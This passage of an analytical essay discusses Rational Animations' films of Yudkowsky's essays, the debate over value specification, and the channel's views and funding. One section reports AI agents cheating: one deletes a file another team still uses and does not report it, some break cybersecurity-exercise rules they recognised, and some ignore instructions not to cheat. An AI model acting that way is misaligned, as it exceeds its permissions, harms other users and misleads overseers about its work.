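The last column of the table shows what happens when the user rules out explosions. In the essay, the user forbids histories in which the building's materials spread over too wide an area, and the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. In the invented example, also ruling out falls would leave only the firefighter, because the table lists just three ways out. A real building has more than anyone could list. The user objects to an explosion because they can foresee that it would kill their mother, but they give the pump only a ban on that event, without the concern behind it.

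Asking for her to survive, instead of for her to be far away, would help, but not enough. The user also wants her to escape without severe burns or lasting terror. Yudkowsky then asks harder questions, such as whether it would be acceptable for the family dog to die while fetching help, or for a convicted murderer to die in her place. He also asks whether her life would be worth every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and whether the answer would change if she had an illness that would kill her within eighteen months. Most people have never considered such questions, but many would have an opinion if one came up.

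Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could capture all these judgements, because a brain is finite. He measures the description's size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. The program for the Pebblesorters' rule would be tiny, but he expects the one for a person's values to be very long. He concludes that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality".

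That is too strong for weak devices. A thermostat follows a crude goal without endangering anyone, because it can do so little. Yudkowsky allows for this by dividing genies into three kinds:

- Genies that are not very powerful or intelligent.
- Genies that share the user's standards, to whom it is safe to say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". The user hardly needs to say even that.
- Genies for which no wish is safe, such as the Outcome Pump.

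The list has no obvious place for a powerful genie that checks with the user before doing anything unusual and stops on command. The Regret Button shows how one version of that idea could go wrong. The pump prevents people from pressing the button, which is easier than preventing regret.

### What the essay was supposed to prove

Eight days after the channel announced the film, AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that recent language models had weakened MIRI's old case that alignment is hard. He distinguished an AI that understands human values from a solution to value specification, which would give people a function they could use to check how good any outcome was. An AI that only understood human values might lie or stay silent. He also treated getting an AI to care about those values as a separate problem.

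GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant. Barnett expected people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an average person's judgement. On this view, the complexity of value means only that an AI has to learn human values, because nobody can write them by hand. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to fail to understand them.

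Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, to show that MIRI had also thought specification was hard. Soares retold the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse sets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett likewise read the wishes essay as being about how hard it is to get a person's ordinary judgements into a wish.

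Yudkowsky replied under the post that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. In the note he added to the essay in May 2024, he complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had once expected superintelligences to struggle to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the essay's point was "the algorithmic complexity of human values", and that he would have used an AI as the central example if he had been writing about what AIs cannot do.

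The essay supports him on that. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so its failures can't show that a machine with understanding would fail in the same way. But Barnett had already disowned the claim that the note rejects. They disagree about whether being able to get a description of human values out of a model makes alignment much easier. Some LessWrong members also doubted Yudkowsky's account of his own essay. One found his denial that it was a parable about AI implausible, and another preferred to keep reading it as one.

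Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language so well before it could match humans in general science. This may explain part of the disagreement. As late as 2010, Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, a machine that could explain human values would have arrived too late to help anyone align a superintelligence.

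Barnett seems right that specification has turned out easier than MIRI's writings suggested. A model with ordinary human judgement would reject the explosion and the fall without needing a rule against either. It is less clear that ordinary judgement would be good enough to guide a superintelligence. If a judge wrongly approved one plan in a million, a machine that searched through a billion plans would find about a thousand that the judge should have rejected. If some of those also scored highest, the machine would choose one of them. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgement, but the judgement has to be more reliable as the search becomes more powerful.

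Because the channel presents the difficulty of stating a wish as a difficulty in building AI, its outer-alignment framing is closer to Barnett's reading than to Yudkowsky's note. The film came out before either the post or the note, so the channel wasn't taking sides. Viewers may conclude from the film that a powerful AI would misunderstand plain English, but neither Barnett nor Yudkowsky believes that.

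### Agents that know the rules and cheat

Today's models can easily explain why nobody wants the building to explode, but some of them still cheat at their work. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

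In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The request left out the other team's needs, just as "farther from the centre" left out the mother's life. But a current model could probably have explained what was wrong with deleting the file.

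In other tests, models broke rules they had plainly understood. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of a cybersecurity exercise or did something the rules prohibited. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while citing them in their written reasoning. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) blames training that rewards finished tasks and penalises only the violations an imperfect monitor catches.

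These results support Yudkowsky's distinction between what an AI can predict and what it prefers, and they are a reason not to trust an agent just because it answers ethical questions well. They are poor evidence for the essay's claim that human values need a very long description. "Don't delete files that other people are using" fits in one sentence, and the agent still deleted the file. The highest cheating rate is almost eighty times the lowest, although all these models learned from large amounts of human writing. For failures of this kind, how developers train a model probably matters more than how complicated human values are.

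## Views, costs and reception

YouTube shows a running view count under each film. The statistics sites that keep dated figures give totals for the channel but no figures for the four Yudkowsky films. vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* recorded the channel totals in April 2025, and OutlierKit recorded them in August 2026.

| | 21 April 2025 (vidIQ) | 17 August 2026 (OutlierKit) |
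|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 351,000 | 470,000 |
| Total views | 22.9 million | 34.2 million |
| Videos | 46 | 118 |

The channel gained about 11.3 million views in those sixteen months, or some 23,000 a day, compared with fewer than 10,000 a day in the month before vidIQ's snapshot. Most of the extra videos are probably Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical clips, because OutlierKit says the channel uploads only about one new video every three months. OutlierKit attributes 27% of all views to Shorts but also says on the same page that the channel has no short-form content, so the breakdown may be unreliable.

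The average number of views per video is a poor estimate for any one video, because the most-viewed, "epic conway's game of life", has 5.5 million, almost a sixth of the total. It shows a cellular automaton and probably predates the channel's current work. OutlierKit lists it as having 22.6 times the views of the channel's typical video, which implies that a typical video has about 240,000. Any of the four films could have far more or far fewer.

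### Reception

The clearest record of the films' reception is on the two forums where Writer announced them. Members vote posts up or down, and votes from members with more points count for more. By March 2026, Writer's LessWrong post announcing the alien film had 144 points, the highest score among Writer's twenty latest posts there. The post for the wishes film had 33 points and no comments. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Writer's posts about the same two films had 43 and 7 points by April 2025.

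The gap between the two films' LessWrong scores probably has more to do with the posts than the animation. The alien post contained the whole of Frost's new script, while the wishes post mainly pointed to an essay that LessWrong members had been able to read for sixteen years. The scores also don't track public popularity. A film the channel made with ControlAI reached 1.4 million views within a few months, but its LessWrong post has 100 points, fewer than the alien film's.

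The comments are few and friendly. Under Rational Animations' post announcing the alien film, one person called it "beautifully animated" and accessible to a wide audience. Another asked what the frozen sleep of most of humanity represented. Someone replied that Yudkowsky describes some details in the original as necessary only to make the world coherent, so the freezing need not stand for anything about AI.

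A LessWrong member who liked the pebble film wondered whether they could have worked out its metaphor without knowing the context. When the channel released the film, it invited viewers to discuss the story on its Discord server and asked those who understood it to give hints without spoiling it for others.

Rational Animations' videos appear to have had some use beyond the forums. The researcher Pablo Stafforini lists the channel's alien film and its wishes film in an online bibliography, with an abstract for each. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum described showing the channel's videos to groups of friends. Neither example shows how common such use is.

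### Who paid for the films

Grants pay for nearly all of the channel's work. Its YouTube earnings are at most about $1,400 a month by vidIQ's estimate, and no more than $228 by a later estimate from OutlierKit. The average video ran for over eleven minutes, according to vidIQ. The channel described its team as about 40 artists, writers and "tech dorks".

The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It made two grants totalling $285,000 in 2021 and added $1,000,000 in May 2023. All the grants paid for animated videos about AI and its risks, along with rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. Open Philanthropy's aim was to increase the number of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, which is narrower than informing the public.

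Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures publish different figures for the February 2024 grant. Open Philanthropy gives €2,740,000, or about $2,980,355, over two years. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) gives €1,370,000, or about $1,495,355, for the same purpose and period. The first euro figure is exactly twice the second. Good Ventures notes that the amount changed in January 2025, so one page may show the grant before an increase and the other after it, but neither page explains the difference.

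The channel later confirmed a total of $4,395,132 from all its funders. If the larger figure for 2024 is right, Open Philanthropy's grants come to $4,265,355, leaving $129,777 from all other funders. But the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, reportedly gave $400,000. The figures may conflict because the channel had not yet received all of the 2024 grant when it confirmed its total.

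All this money covers the whole channel, including films on global poverty, charter cities and uploading minds. Counting videos doesn't show how much of it went to the four Yudkowsky films, because a seven-minute reading of a finished essay and a longer film with a new script take different amounts of work.

### The cost-effectiveness study

The channel's total comes from a study of what donors get for their money when they fund videos on AI safety. In September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared ten or so channels and podcasts. Austin Chen works at Manifund, a charitable funding platform that had itself paid for such videos, and Marcus Abramovitch, who chose most of the weights, helps to distribute its money. They wanted a unit that would let donors compare projects, as health charities compare the cost of a year of healthy life. They settled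 on the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × *Q*<sub>a</sub> × *Q*<sub>f</sub> × *Q*<sub>m</sub>

They then divided the result by the cost in dollars, counting unpaid work at a market wage and subtracting any income from advertising and sponsors. For channels that didn't supply their own data, including Rational Animations, they assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video on average.

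The three weights are matters of judgement:

- *Q*<sub>a</sub> is the value of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more money, influence or relevant talent counts as more. Rational Animations received 4.
- *Q*<sub>f</sub> measures how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The standard is the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade. If two minutes of another video are worth one of his, that video scores 0.5.
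- *Q*<sub>m</sub> runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the message matches what the person doing the rating wants viewers to hear.

A hypothetical twelve-minute film that cost $100,000 and drew 500,000 views would be watched for two million minutes if viewers saw a third of it on average. Weights of 4, 0.5 and 0.5 multiply to 1, so the film would yield 20 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch found that good channels produced between 150 and 300. They calculated that a dollar would buy about eight minutes of attention through YouTube advertising, or ten if a donor paid people the world's average wage to watch.

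Rational Animations came eighth in the ranking, although it had the most views. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and was ranked himself, found this surprising for a channel with some of the highest production standards on the list. He objected in particular to the weight of 12 given to Miles's audience, three times the weight given to Rational Animations' audience. In his view, people think of Miles first because he started early and shows his face, whereas Rational Animations is a team.

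Abramovitch replied that he had asked about fifty people to name creators of AI safety videos. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch had met most of the fifty at a San Francisco venue and a social event, and he accepted that this biased the sample towards people close to AI safety. Their answers are good evidence that Miles reached that group, but weak evidence about the average viewer of either channel.

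His other reply, which matters more for Rational Animations, was that the channel also ranked eighth before he applied any weights, because it had spent more than all the others combined. Tripling its audience weight would triple its adjusted score but leave its cost per minute of viewing unchanged.

Other critics disputed the use of minutes. The hundredth minute someone spends on a subject probably changes their mind less than the first, so multiplying by length favours long podcasts. When a forum member recalculated the ranking by views per dollar, Rational Animations fell to ninth of ten, even though its films are short, at about eleven minutes. It had 5 views per dollar, against 36 for AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

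Some of the data were badly wrong. Trazzi showed that his TikTok clips had about nine times the viewing time per dollar that the study listed, even at the cost Abramovitch preferred. The study put Miles's cost at $1 million, an estimate meant to include years of unpaid work, but he had received roughly $300,000 in grants. The study also listed 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which was the figure for the institute's whole YouTube channel. Trazzi counted about one million for the podcast itself, or 2 views per dollar at the study's estimated cost of $500,000, which would put the podcast below Rational Animations.

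The calculation could have made Rational Animations look less cost-effective than it was, because the 2024 grant was for two years and part of it may have paid for films that had not yet come out in September 2025 and had no views to count. It could also have made the channel look more cost-effective, because Abramovitch's program collected the views of every video on a channel. These would have included the views of the Game of Life video, which had millions and probably cost donors nothing.

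The study gives good reason to think that Rational Animations pays more per view than most of its peers. Its answer to whether those views are worth more rests mainly on the assumptions behind its weights. Chen was more confident in the order of the channels than in the value of a quality-adjusted minute, and Abramovitch did not think the results should cause large shifts in funding.

### Views, understanding and action

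A view records that someone started a video, but doesn't distinguish a newcomer from a forum member who read the essay in 2008, or someone who followed the argument from someone who enjoyed the pictures. The LessWrong member who liked the pebble film but doubted that they could have decoded it alone would count the same as a viewer who learned the orthogonality thesis from it. Viewing time is somewhat better because it shows whether people stayed, but a person can watch to the end and misunderstand. OutlierKit describes the audience as mostly male and under 35, but infers this from video titles and similar channels without asking any viewers.

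*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposed counting what people do after watching. It compared two videos that promoted the same ControlAI tool for emailing elected representatives about AI. One was Rational Animations' film with ControlAI, which is not a Yudkowsky adaptation and had 1.4 million views. The other, from a much smaller channel called Siliconversations, led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. At that rate, the Rational Animations film would have produced 35,000 emails.

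Rational Animations' larger film produced far fewer than 2,000 emails, as Trazzi understood from people at ControlAI and Rational Animations, though he gave no exact number. He thought this was because Siliconversations had made emailing the whole point of its video, even promising a "17-second trick" in the title, whereas the larger film was about AI risk in general. The comparison shows how much a direct request matters. It is a poor test of which film taught viewers more, because someone can understand an argument without writing to a politician.

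Trazzi himself warned that counting emails could be short-sighted, since a video may be the first step towards a career change that takes years. This caution applies strongly to the Yudkowsky films. The pebble story has no call to action, so it would score near zero on a count of emails however much its viewers had learned.

Surveys can measure a change of mind more directly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks mainly through newspapers and magazines, asks people before and after they see an article or video whether they consider AI a threat to humanity's existence. Its founder reported that on average 22% changed their minds and kept their new view. A survey on the pebble film would need a more specific question, such as whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share human values. It would also need a comparison group that watched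 something else.
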